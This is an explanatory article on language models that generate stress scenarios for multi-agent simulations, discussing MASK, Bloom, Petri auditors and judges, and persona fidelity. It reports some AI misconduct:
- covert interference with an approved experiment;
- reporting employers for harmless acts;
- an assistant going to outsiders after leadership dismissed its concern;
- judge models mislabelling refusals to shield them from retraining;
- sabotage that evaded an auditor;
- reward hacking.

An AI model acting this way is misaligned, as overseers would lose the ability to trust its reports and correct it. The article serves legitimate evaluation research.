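# Language models as generators of stress scenarios for multi-agent simulations

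## Simulated agent ecosystems and the search for their failures

An AI agent is a large language model (a neural network that produces text) working in a loop: it plans a step, acts through software tools, reads the result and continues. Several agents that affect one another through messages, trades, shared tools or shared data form an agent ecosystem. Before such a group handles real money or real customers, its owners can run the agents in a simulated world, where a wrong payment loses no real money. What they learn depends heavily on what goes wrong in the simulation. Engineers have long chosen these problems by hand or with search programs. They can now have a language model choose them, and the model, together with its prompts and search procedure, then serves as a scenario generator.

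Simulation matters more because there is little real experience with multi-agent systems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute that draws on talks with industry, found that in mid-2026 firms owned many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The main exception is coding tools that start several worker agents in parallel, though agents belonging to different staff also encounter each other in shared documents, calendars and code. Firms seldom publish the failures they find internally, so there is little record to learn from.

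### What a simulation contains

In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) list four things a simulation of this kind has to reproduce: an environment that responds to actions and changes over time; the agents, with their models, prompts, tools and memory; the infrastructure that carries their messages and holds their shared data; and the controls around them, such as access rights and monitoring. They advise configuring the agents exactly as for deployment, because rewording a prompt or adding a tool can change the group's behaviour so much that the simulation in effect tests a different agent.

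A test also needs a failure criterion, which is the stated condition that counts as failure, and a judge, which is the model or program that determines whether a run met that criterion. The agents being tested are called the target agents. Other agents may be present only for the target agents to interact with.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) put up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents into a market with only five possible actions: searching, sending a text message, proposing an order, paying and fetching new messages. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market of 100 agents with 31 types of action over 30 days, in two-hour steps. Each agent in *BazaarBench* has an inventory, something it wants to buy, a maximum price, a minimum selling price and a probability of acting in any given step. The simulator keeps its own record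 of who owns what and in which condition. A simple comparison with that record therefore detects several kinds of failure, such as a seller committing one phone to two buyers. Wang and colleagues used a language model with written grading rules to judge breaches that show up only in wording, such as an invented reputation.

A smaller, invented market is easier to reason about. In it, 20 purchasing agents order stock, 5 supplier agents quote prices and accept orders, and 1 payment agent settles the bills. A run fails if more than a quarter of orders are unpaid or duplicated within 50 steps. Nobody has built this market, and the figures given for it here are calculated rather than measured.

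Suppose 20 purchasing agents each need to place two orders, and the payment agent's confirmations arrive late. Some purchasing agents conclude that their orders were lost and send them again. If six agents repeat both orders, 12 of the 52 orders are duplicates (23%) and the run passes. If seven do, 14 of the 54 are duplicates (26%) and the run fails. The judge can be a few lines of code that read the ledger.

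### How groups fail where single agents do not

An agent that repeats an unconfirmed order is behaving sensibly and would probably pass a test on its own, but damage results when many agents do it at once. Reid and colleagues warn in their 2025 report that individually safe agents may not be safe as a group. They describe six ways that groups of agents controlled by one organisation can fail. Of these, cascading reliability failures, conformity bias and monoculture collapse are the most directly relevant to test design.

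In a cascade, one agent makes a mistake and another relies on it. In one worked example, a forecasting agent in a supply chain misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units". The procurement agent then orders material for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. These three agents each handle their own task competently, given the information they received.

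How readily errors grow in this way is a matter of dispute. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted single false claims in groups of collaborating agents and tracked the average probability that an agent had come to rely on the claim. They speak of false consensus when this figure stays above a set threshold for several rounds in a row, which is a good example of a failure criterion that only makes sense for a group. In their model an agent passes the claim to each reader with probability β per round and drops it with probability δ. A small error grows at first if

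βρ(A) > δ,

where A is the table of who reads whom and ρ(A), its spectral radius, measures how strongly the connections feed back on themselves. When all n agents read one another, ρ(A) equals n − 1, so a claim that dies out between two agents may take off among twenty. In four different communication patterns the measure ended between 82% and 100%.

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found nearly the opposite. They passed answers along chains of different models and scored the unsupported claims in each version. Over three agents the score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, while factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Every agent in these chains also received the original question, which gave it something to check the earlier answers against. So the outcome seems to depend on details of the set-up, which is a reason to simulate the particular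 system instead of arguing from a general rule. Both experiments concern agents working together on answers, so they provide little evidence about agents that trade.

Conformity bias is the tendency of agents to reinforce their peers' errors instead of checking them. Each new agreement adds to the pressure on those still undecided. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that when agents in a debate reached a premature consensus, the group went on to ignore a correction in 16.5% of cases, 1.62 times the rate in debates without a premature consensus. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list, although people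 repeatedly told them it did not exist.

Monoculture collapse can happen without any conversation between agents. Agents that run on the same or similar models have the same blind spots, so they fail together on the same input. Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, studied more than 350 language models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Bansal and colleagues also found that every model they tested in their market favoured the first offer to arrive, choosing it in 60% to 100% of cases. One buyer with this bias does little harm, but a market full of them rewards businesses for answering fast, whatever the quality or price of what they sell.

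Suppose each of the 20 purchasing agents in the invented market has a 10% chance of repeating its orders when confirmations are late. If the agents decide independently, seven or more will repeat their orders in about one run out of 420. If they all run on one model and react identically to the same late message, all 20 will do so in one run out of ten. Testing a single agent would give 10% in both cases. Real agents presumably lie somewhere between these extremes, and only a test of the whole group can show where.

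In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues reclassify monoculture and conformity as conditions that make false consensus more likely. The older division is still useful for testing because experimenters can vary which models the agents run on (monoculture) and whether the agents see one another's answers (conformity).

### Why ordinary runs seldom show the serious failures

Small failures are common. In the three markets that Wang and colleagues ran under ordinary instructions, about 32% to 54% of agreed deals went through despite being linked to at least one safety failure. In later tests, all five models tried to promise the same item to several buyers. This was partly because the simulated platform does not reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer. Still, finding such failures does not require a sophisticated search. Only failures that take down a large part of the ecosystem are rare,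 and these tend to require several conditions at once.

If confirmations are late in one out of 20 ordinary runs of the invented market, and the agents decide independently, the market fails in roughly one run out of 8,400. An engineer would need about 25,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, with up to 1,300 model calls per run if all 26 agents act in all 50 steps. A hundred runs without a failure would be almost no evidence that the market is safe. Imposing the delay in every run cuts the number of runs needed to about 1,250. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend deliberate interventions rather than long repetition of normal conditions when the aim is to explore unlikely events.

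### Older ways of choosing tests

The simplest way to choose an intervention is to ask experts for a list. Their suggestions are usually plausible and easy to obtain, but they are limited to what the experts can imagine. This limitation is worse for agents with a broad remit. As Reid and colleagues point out, conventional risk assessment requires an assessor to list a system's activities in advance, which nobody can do for a general-purpose agent.

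Random sampling avoids the experts' preferences. The tester draws conditions from a statistical model of the operating environment, runs the system and counts failures. Done properly, this gives an estimate of how often the system fails, which an expert's list does not. When failures are rare, however, it takes a large number of samples, as calculated above. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), written with aviation in mind, identifies this as the main drawback.

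Numerical search makes better use of its runs by using the results so far to decide what to try next. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three goals for such a search: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, or estimating the probability of failure. Adaptive stress testing pursues the second goal by searching for the most probable sequence of disturbances that makes a system fail. These methods developed around autonomous driving and flight, where a tester can describe much of a situation in numbers such as speeds and distances. In the invented market, a numerical search could vary the length of a payment delay or the size of a price jump, but it would not produce a supplier that sends the same bill twice in different words unless somebody had already made that a parameter.

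### What a language model can propose

A language model can write that supplier and the rest of the situation, including scenarios, personas and perturbations. A scenario is a starting situation plus the events, tasks and participants that a run will contain, such as a shortage of printer paper in the week when all 20 purchasing agents must restock. A persona is a description of goals, traits and knowledge that a language model acts out as one simulated participant, such as a supplier short of cash that presses for early payment. Personas form part of a scenario. A perturbation is a change to a scenario or to a running simulation, like the late confirmations. It has meaning only in relation to a version without it, so it is the natural tool for comparisons.

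Wang and colleagues had a language model write each trader's persona and past dealings, but took the goods and starting prices from a public sample of eBay listings so that the model could not influence them. They saved the market at day 30, copied it, and in some copies gave 20 agents sales targets and deadlines. In total, attempts to promise one item to several buyers rose from 71 without the targets and deadlines to 107 with them. The researchers ran each combination of market, model and instruction only once, so chance may account for part of any single difference, but the number of attempts rose for all five models.

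Language models are attractive as scenario generators because they draw on knowledge of many fields and can propose scenarios without anyone listing the possibilities first. The same model can invent a customs dispute, a hospital's emergency order or a badly translated contract, and present it in the medium the agents use to communicate with each other.

Generating scenarios with a language model makes it harder to estimate how likely a failure is. A sampling method starts from stated probabilities, whereas a language model that proposes late confirmations gives no reliable estimate of how often they occur. In the invented market, the failure rate could be one in 420 runs or one in 8,400, depending on how often confirmations are late. The scenarios may also lack variety, because language models are prone to mode collapse, returning a few typical answers where many are possible. A thousand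 generated scenarios may contain only a dozen distinct ideas.

Independence may be the hardest to achieve. The generator, the target agents and the judge often belong to one model family, meaning models from one developer that share data, methods or ancestry. If they all treat a repeated bill as a new one, the generator is unlikely to propose a repeated bill as a test, the payment agent will pay any that appears, and the judge will record a successful run.

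## The loop that writes, runs and judges scenarios

A language model that lists possible problems once, without seeing any results, works much like a quick, well-read expert. It has no information about which problems the target agents already handle. Researchers therefore usually put the model in a loop. The model receives a description of the agents and writes a scenario, a simulator runs it, a judge scores the run, and the result goes into the prompt for the next scenario.

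In the invented market, the generator might propose late payment confirmations, and the run might pass with 23% of orders duplicated. If the loop returns only "passed", the generator will probably abandon late confirmations. If it returns the 23% figure and the 25% limit, the generator has a reason to try a longer delay. Designers of such loops have made quite different choices about how much of each result to return.

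### MASK, a loop around a hundred agents

*Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations* (2025) introduced MASK (Multi Agent Simulation Kaleidoscopic-teaming), an early loop with several agents in a run. MASK has a society of 100 agents of eight types, including science, finance, food and music agents, with 32 tools between them. All 100 run on the model under test and differ only in their tools and system prompts, the standing instructions that define an agent's role.

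In each iteration, MASK picks one or more agents at random. The scenario generator, or "kaleidoscope", receives a description of them and generates a scenario that they should be able to complete with their tools. Another model, the orchestrator, selects which agent acts next and ends the scenario when it judges the task complete or after ten interactions. Several judge models review the whole record, including the agents' written reasoning, and score each agent from −2 (untrustworthy, with catastrophic harm) to 2 (trustworthy and of significant benefit to the others and to society). Each agent's final score is the lowest that any judge gave it. A last model, the insight gatherer, summarises each agent's weaknesses for the generator's next prompt. Every experiment ran for 100 iterations.

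Whenever the orchestrator selects an agent, it also adds a belief or an emotional state to that agent's instructions, and it is prompted to choose one likely to make the agent act unethically. For example, it may tell one agent to be angry and warn another that its colleagues will consider it a failure unless it misbehaves. All of MASK's results therefore describe conduct under deliberate pressure and are a poor guide to how often the same agents would misbehave without it.

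In one published run, five agents join a secret project to build an AI model before a rival organisation does. The science agent searches a materials tool for "restricted neural catalysts" and suggests that a small group keep its findings from the rest. The music agent offers to hide research data inside songs. These plans are unethical, but most could not have worked because the agents' tools have almost nothing to do with building AI models. The generator was also told to supply only a description, but it added that the agents' performance would depend on how well they balanced ethics against the deadline. Agents should not be told this if the aim is to see how they behave naturally.

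### What feedback added

The MASK researchers compared three strategies for prompting the generator. The zero-shot strategy shows it no past scenarios. Optimization with Past Scenarios Only (PSO) adds every scenario the selected agents have already faced, with their scores. Optimization with Contrastive Scenarios and Rewards (CSR) sorts this history into scenarios that made the agents fail and scenarios they handled safely. It instructs the generator to write more scenarios like those that caused failures, and keeps a running count of the generator's successes.

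The name "zero-shot" is slightly misleading, because the published prompt for that strategy contains four example scenarios and the insight gatherer's summary of weaknesses. Since this baseline already includes some feedback, the comparison shows what past scenarios add to the summary, but not what the summary itself contributes.

The following table gives the share of scenarios in which at least one agent received a negative score, with a measure of repetition in brackets. The generators were Nova Lite, a small Amazon model, and DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The target models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the figures do not describe current agents.

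| Generator | Target model | Zero-shot | PSO | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Lite | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% (0.60) | 82% (0.85) | 75% (0.80) |
| Nova Lite | Nova Pro | 29% (0.61) | 33% (0.72) | 24% (0.80) |
| DeepSeek R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% (0.35) | 7% (0.35) | 11% (0.33) |
| DeepSeek R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47% (0.34) | 27% (0.40) | 66% (0.31) |
| DeepSeek R1 | Nova Pro | 50% (0.35) | 59% (0.36) | 70% (0.34) |

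CSR beat the zero-shot strategy in seven of the eight pairings of generator and target model, and PSO beat it in five. Feedback failed most clearly when DeepSeek R1 tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet. PSO's plain list of past scenarios cut the share of successful ones from 47% to 27%, while CSR's sorted list raised it to 66%. Each figure is based on 100 scenarios, so differences of up to about 14 points can arise by chance when success rates are near 50%, and many of the smaller gains and losses may be noise. DeepSeek R1's 20-point loss with PSO and its gains of 19 and 20 points with CSR are less likely to be due to chance.

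Even these gains may not come from the contrast between successes and failures. The CSR prompt also describes a score below 20 as very poor and calls for more aggressive scenarios, and these instructions alone might have raised the numbers. The agents also had little history to draw on. A sample of 50 scenarios that one researcher checked by hand included 156 agents, or about three per scenario. At that rate, 100 iterations test each of the 100 agents about three times, and for the first third of the run the average agent has been in less than one past scenario. A longer run or a smaller society would test feedback more fairly.

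The bracketed figures are scores from BLEU, a machine translation metric that measures how many short word sequences texts have in common. The researchers calculated each scenario's average score against all the other generated scenarios, so a higher figure means more repetition. Including past scenarios in the prompt raised Nova Lite's score from about 0.60 to between 0.72 and 0.85. DeepSeek R1's score started near 0.35 and stayed between 0.31 and 0.40. Nova Lite apparently reused the wording of the scenarios in its prompt, although the prompt told it not to repeat them. If most of the successful scenarios are near-copies, an 82% success rate represents fewer distinct weaknesses than it suggests. However, BLEU compares only wording, so it can miss scenarios that repeat an idea in different words.

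*Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations* also reports that, in every setting, scenarios with several agents exposed failures more often than scenarios with one. This would be the most important result for agent ecosystems, but the measure is biased towards it, because a scenario counts as a failure if any agent in it fails. If each agent independently had a 20% chance of failing, scenarios with one agent would fail 20% of the time and scenarios with three agents 49% of the time. Showing that interaction causes failures would require scoring the same agents alone and together on comparable tasks.

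Taking the worst judge's score inflates the count in a similar way. If three judges each wrongly flag 5% of safe agents as unsafe, and their errors are independent, together they flag 14%. The hand check is somewhat reassuring, though only one person, an author of the paper, did it. That author's scores had a rank correlation of 0.869 with the judges' scores (1 would mean the same order). The author also agreed with 90.7% of the judges' decisions, but read the judges' reasons before deciding whether to agree.

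### Bloom and the measurement of one behaviour

MASK searches for unethical conduct of any kind. A tester often has a narrower question, such as how readily a purchasing agent repeats an order, and needs many scenarios about that behaviour. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool for this purpose from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The paper's experiments all concern single agents.

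The user supplies a "seed", a configuration file with a description of the behaviour, optional example transcripts and the choice of models. Bloom then works in four stages:

1. In the understanding stage, a model reads the seed and writes out how the behaviour shows itself and why it matters.
2. In ideation, it writes the scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user, a system prompt for the target agent and an example of how the behaviour might appear.
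3. In the rollout, a model plays the user and invents the results of any tools while the target agent responds.
4. In judgment, a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and a "meta-judge" reports on the whole set.

Bloom's main result is the elicitation rate, the share of runs that score 7 or more. Feedback comes from a person, who reads sample runs and corrects the seed before starting the full test. Bloom does not feed the scores into the next batch.

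Nobody knows how often an ordinary model flatters or deceives, so Gupta and colleagues made cases with a known answer. They instructed each altered model to behave in one of ten unusual ways, such as growing steadily more cheerful during a conversation or attributing moral worth to objects. They hid these instructions from the models that ran and judged the tests, and compared 50 runs of each altered model with 50 runs of the same model unaltered. Bloom separated nine of the ten pairs. The exception was self-promotion, which hardly counts as a miss because the transcripts showed that the unaltered model promoted itself about as much. However, all ten behaviours had been described to Bloom beforehand, and an instruction produces them far more regularly than a market produces a cascade.

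The researchers also labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those from various judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Both had an advantage because the researchers had refined the judge's prompt using errors these models made. Agreement was highest for very low and very high scores. When the judges scored the same transcripts five times, GPT-5's scores often changed, while Claude Sonnet 4's almost never did. Such consistency is useful but doesn't rule out systematic errors.

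Bloom lets the user set how varied the scenarios are. For a set of 50 with a diversity setting of 0.2, the generator writes ten distinct scenarios and then four variations of each. The meta-judge's ratings of variety followed the setting closely. A low setting would suit a tester who already suspects late confirmations and wants to try many versions of them, while a high one would suit a tester with no particular suspicion.

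Across five runs of each of 50 scenarios, some reliably produced the behaviour, some reliably did not, and the results of those in between could change from run to run. This pattern is partly arithmetic, since an average close to 1 or 10 leaves little room for variation, but it still matters for loops with automatic feedback. MASK ran each scenario once, so luck could decide whether a borderline scenario was listed as a success or a failure, and the generator would then have imitated or avoided it for no good reason.

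#### How the choice of model changes the test

Gupta and colleagues got a different test when they changed the model that writes the scenarios. They asked four models to write 100 questions each that would reveal political bias. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly wrote questions asking for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly wrote questions about policy. GPT-5's questions were almost all politically neutral, Grok 4's leaned more towards the Democrats than any other model's, and Kimi K2 wrote noticeably more questions with a conservative slant. No set-up produced many questions about culture, one of the three types the researchers counted. A tester using only one generator could not notice such a gap from the results.

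The results also depend on which model runs the scenarios. Four models ran the same 50 scenarios for each of three odd behaviours. For growing cheerfulness, the altered and unaltered models differed by about one point when GPT-5 played the user and by about six points with the other three. In very long tests, with a limit of 25 turns, the model running the scenario stopped too soon in 45% of runs because it declared prematurely that the behaviour had appeared.

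Comparisons between target models were more reliable than absolute rates, but they still varied with the set-up. Bloom ranked four Claude models for self-preferential bias, the tendency to favour one's own work when acting as a neutral judge, in the same order as Anthropic's earlier hand-built test. The researchers then varied the set-up and measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings match and 0 when there is no agreement. W was 0.66 across different numbers of examples, 0.63 across conversation lengths and only 0.38 across levels of reasoning effort by the model running the test. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased almost every time, but the order of the other three changed.

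The researchers say Bloom is less suitable for checking whether a task was really completed, because the judge may be unable to verify this. This is another reason to have a program count duplicate orders.

### Petri's auditor, target and judge

Bloom now writes scenarios and grading rules for Petri, a more exploratory tool that then runs the tests, according to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and later handed it to Meridian Labs, a non-profit evaluation group.

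Besides a target agent and a judge, Petri has an auditor, a model that designs and conducts the test. A person starts the process with a seed instruction, which describes in ordinary language what to investigate. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor then writes the target's system prompt, declares the tools the target may use and sends a first message. It reads each response, makes up the results of any tool calls, since no real code runs behind the tools, and may add a new message before the target's next turn. The judge gives scores from 1 to 10 with written reasons that cite particular messages. It also scores the audit itself, for example on whether it was realistic or got stuck in a loop, and Meridian Labs advises checking these scores first.

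The auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point, which removes the abandoned branch from the target's context but not from the auditor's. Suppose the auditor is playing a supplier and sends the payment agent the same bill twice. If the agent spots the repetition, the auditor can return to the moment before the second bill and send it again with a new number and different wording. Retrying like this makes the search for failures much more efficient, but failure rates become harder to interpret. An agent that fails in 10% of independent attempts would fail at least once in five attempts about 41% of the time.

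Anthropic first used Petri to test 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Some models tried to report their fictional employers for plainly harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. A whistleblowing score alone would not have shown that the acts were harmless. Later versions of Petri added measures to make the tests look more like real use.

Rollback gives the auditor feedback within one run. More recent evidence suggests that records of earlier runs help the auditor less than one would expect. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri with four pairings of auditor and target on coding tasks. In some runs, the auditor could read transcripts of the target's earlier performance on a related benchmark. This raised the average score for reward hacking (using unintended workarounds to complete impossible tasks) in all four pairings, in one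 case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of the increase remained when the researchers replaced the transcripts with just the abstract of the benchmark's paper.

The auditor's improvement came mostly from a clear explanation of the failure it was supposed to provoke. The transcripts had no consistent effect on harmful compliance or sycophancy, and their effect on reward hacking disappeared when Slater and colleagues framed that behaviour differently. Giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered the reward-hacking score in two pairings, from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because nearly every combination had 20 runs, but the target model was the same in each comparison and only the auditor's reading material changed. A tester of the invented market might benefit more from a paragraph on how duplicate orders arise than from transcripts of old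 runs.

### From one target agent to several

A standard Petri test has only one real target. If the scenario calls for colleagues or trading partners, the auditor plays them. In *MultiPetri*, Haider (2026) identified this as a gap and proposed an extension in which several real models interact, but has reported no results so far.

Another extension from 2026 lets one auditor work with several targets. The auditor has a separate channel to each target and two extra tools, one for choosing which target to address and one for passing a message from one target to another. The user decides who may communicate with whom, for example one boss with several subordinates or a group of equals. In one example, three agents have to agree on a sensitive decision, and the auditor relays their messages to see whether two of them can pressure the third into giving in. The judge scores each target separately.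 The extension came out as a tool, without measured results.

Only one agent is active at a time in this design, which is manageable with three agents and a limit of 40 turns. The invented market has 26 agents and can require 1,300 actions in a run. If each action and the auditor's response took 20 seconds, a run would last more than seven hours. A simulator that let all agents act at once would need only 50 rounds. Under MASK's limit of ten interactions, at least 16 of the 26 agents would never act.

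The auditor also has to remember what every agent knows, which may be a bigger problem than time. When relaying messages among 26 agents, it could easily pass on a delayed confirmation too early or mention an order that the recipient should not know about. An ordinary program, by contrast, can hold back a message for exactly ten steps every time.

*Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a life-simulation game as the world and had the evaluator play one member of a family of five characters. The evaluator could inspect the state of the game but could influence it only by talking and acting as the other characters do. For each of 32 criteria, such as handling a conflict well, it planned a situation, brought it about and watched how the target character reacted. It collected enough evidence for a verdict in 92% of cases. Two judges that could only read records of ordinary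 play did so in 56% and 54% of cases, and in only around 20% for criteria about conflict, because conflicts seldom arose on their own.

The active evaluator also matched human verdicts more often, in 70% of cases compared with 33% and 40%, but it identified only 87 of the 144 failures that people had marked. A market is very different from a household of five, but this arrangement should scale better than a single auditor because the simulator keeps the records and the evaluator plays only one participant. In the invented market, the evaluator could pose as a supplier that bills twice. It could not delay everyone's confirmations, because no participant can, so a tester would still need perturbations from outside.

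### Human hypotheses, and judges that object

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), published on Anthropic's research blog in July 2026, relied more on people than the loops described so far, which leave much of the thinking to models. The researchers first formed hypotheses about situations in which an agent might do harm and wrote them up as seed instructions. Petri ran these, and the researchers read the transcripts, revised the instructions and tried again. Once they had a convincing case, they ran the scenario 20 times on each of about a dozen models, with GPT-5.5 as judge.

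In one scenario, an AI research agent disagrees with an experiment that its team has approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid its interference in 11 of them. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered covertly, and one did so once. Lynch and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking, because they developed the scenario largely by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A low rate for another model may only mean that nobody searched for a version of the scenario that would have made it interfere. Twenty runs is also a small sample, so a model with no failures could still have a true failure rate as high as 16%.

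Another scenario shows how many parts one auditor may have to play. Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant in a fictional safety team and discovered evidence that a published result was misleading. The auditor followed a script covering several days, in which it played a junior researcher, three of her colleagues and the company's leadership, and it was told never to suggest telling outsiders. The leadership dismissed the concern, and the assistant tried to reach outsiders itself but failed. It then gave the junior researcher the evidence and helped her word a post to researchers at other companies. This is some evidence of how the assistant behaves, but little evidence of how five independent colleagues would have influenced each other, because a single model wrote all their lines and knew the plot.

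People also catch things that the automatic steps miss. In an exercise with three deliberately sabotaging models, Anthropic found that its automated auditing agent exposed only one. A person reading transcripts found the evidence against the other two.

Judge models can give wrong answers because of what they are told the answers will be used for. Lynch and colleagues gave judge models 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had followed its instructions. The correct answer was no. When the prompt added that transcripts marked "no" would be used to train future models not to refuse in this way, five Claude judges gave the wrong answer in 62% to 86% of calls. In some of these calls, the judge acknowledged the refusal in its written reasoning but still answered "yes". When the prompt reversed the stated consequence,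 Claude Opus 4.8's error rate dropped from 74% to 3%. Judges from other developers were wrong in 1% to 14% of calls, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend.

Petri's auditor behaved similarly when it had to label the target at the end of a test. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in seven and GPT-5.4 in none. When the consequence was reversed, there were no errors in 30 runs. With a stricter definition of compliance, one judge, Claude Mythos Preview, reduced its wrong answers from 86% to 7%, but it then returned no valid label in 76% of calls, usually because it declined to give one.

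When the judge misses a failure, the error also affects later scenarios, because the generator receives a note that the scenario found nothing and moves on to something else. For failures that only a language model can recognise, a sensible precaution is to omit from the judge's prompt any mention of what will happen to agents it marks as failing.

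## Hostile and unusual agent personas

Testing whether the payment agent in the invented market pays the same bill twice requires a supplier that sends the bill twice. A language model has to play that supplier believably for up to 50 steps, and language models play some hostile or unusual roles better than others.

### What goes into a persona

A persona usually starts as about a page of text. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, used profiles averaging about 590 words, with 28 fields covering personal details, personality, relationships, motivations and abilities. For a trading simulation, the designer must also decide what the agent knows and owns. A supplier short of cash might know, for example, that the payment agent checks bill numbers but not delivery notes. The whole text goes into the system prompt of the model that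 plays the supplier. The simulator should keep the records of stock and money, because a model may sell 60 boxes of paper even if its prompt lists only 40.

Concordia, a software library for simulating groups of agents, can give a persona a past to act on by generating formative memories from early life onwards. In the set-up used in *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026), the model chooses each response by working out what kind of situation it is in, what kind of person it is playing and what such a person would do.

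A hostile persona seeks gains at others' expense, such as payment for goods it never sent. A difficult persona has a legitimate goal but pursues it awkwardly, perhaps by withholding its delivery address until the third request. A careless supplier bills twice by mistake, and an odd one might insist on pricing everything by the dozen. Fraud and oversight can look the same in the ledger, but when the payment agent objects, a fraudster changes the bill number and tries again, while a careless supplier apologises. Testers need both hostile and difficult personas because serious failures can occur without an attacker. For example, AI Village agents spent four days looking for an invented contact list.

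### How well language models play villains

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, built a test called Moral RolePlay from 800 fictional characters in 325 scenes. It has 200 characters at each of four moral levels: moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Each model received a profile, a scene and an instruction to portray the character as an expert actor. Language models acting as raters then listed everything in the performance that contradicted the character's traits, and rated each inconsistency from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The fidelity score is

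S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T,

where D is the sum of these ratings, Dₘ is the highest single rating and T is the number of turns the character speaks. The last term compensates longer performances for their greater opportunity for error.

The average score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the decline came between the flawed characters and the egoists (0.43), with only another 0.09 between egoists and villains. Models seem to start struggling when characters are self-interested, rather than only when they are malicious. This is a problem for market simulations, where traders are normally self-interested. For performances of equal length, though, the whole gap between paragons and villains amounts to only about one extra minor inconsistency per character.

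The kind of error a model makes when playing a villain may matter more than its score. Yi and colleagues found that models often replaced subtle manipulation with open aggression. In one scene, two scheming rulers try to outwit each other. GLM-4.6, the best of 18 models and model settings at playing villains, wrote a tense exchange of veiled provocations, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and physical threats. A payment agent can easily recognise an openly aggressive supplier, so an ecosystem might pass a test against such villains and still be deceived by a polite fraudster.

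### Is safety training the cause?

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which rewards honesty and helpfulness. Among villains, the traits with the highest penalties included hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness. The Claude models, which Yi and colleagues regard as strongly safety-trained, came between 10th and 16th in the villain ranking. But loyalty drew a higher average penalty than cruelty among both egoists (3.59 against 3.46) and villains (3.74 against 3.33), which fits this explanation poorly because safety training gives models no obvious reason to struggle with loyalty. The raters were also language models and may misjudge what a subtle villain would do.

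Comparing one model before and after a stage of training is a better test of the cause. Jun and colleagues compared OLMo 3.1 32B before and after preference training, which teaches a model to produce answers people prefer. They staged conversations among three characters and scored them for quality. The quality gap between mostly moral and mostly immoral casts was 4.53 points before preference training and 7.63 after. Fidelity to the profiles of immoral characters fell from 13.44 to 7.01, while for moral characters it rose slightly, from 15.88 to 16.67. Preference training therefore probably makes the problem worse, at least in this model, but it cannot be the whole cause because a gap existed before it.

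The same study also comes closest to replicating Moral RolePlay. It tested five open models with 211 personas, and immoral casts scored lower every time, by 5.89 to 9.22 points. Human raters saw the same trend. Scores fell most for the characters' motivations, especially their goals and morals, while personality traits such as extraversion held up fairly well. A model playing a greedy supplier may therefore get the character's personality right but fail to act on greedy motives.

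*RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined models' decisions in a role instead of their performances. It gave 17 models nearly 24,000 dilemmas in which a role's values conflicted with ethical ones, such as profit against legality. Twelve of the models sided with the role in fewer than half of the cases. GPT-5.1 did so in 25% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 13%. Some of the ethical choices may have been in character, since GPT-4o had written each role's values specifically to oppose the ethical option, and a real compliance officer might well report a breach. Even so, a tester should check what a hostile persona does in the ledger as well as what it writes.

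All these studies used models from 2025 or earlier. The July 2026 version of *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi et al.) has the same average scores, so it remains open whether models from late 2026 play villains better. Mode collapse could also explain why agents are too nice. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), which examines why simulated agents cooperate so much, calls it the most plausible alternative explanation and the least tested. If mode collapse were the cause, giving agents varied backstories and preferences should produce some that refuse to cooperate.

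A model that plays villains badly may still do harm when it has no villain persona. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), models without such personas decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to their group. Without communication or a manager, a Claude model cooperated every time, a Grok model in 16% of cases and a Qwen model never. The Qwen model also broke 13.3% of its 143 explicit promises. Qwen3-Max, which may be a different version from the Qwen model in this study, had come last in Yi and colleagues' villain ranking.

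### Giving the agent an objective and a strategy

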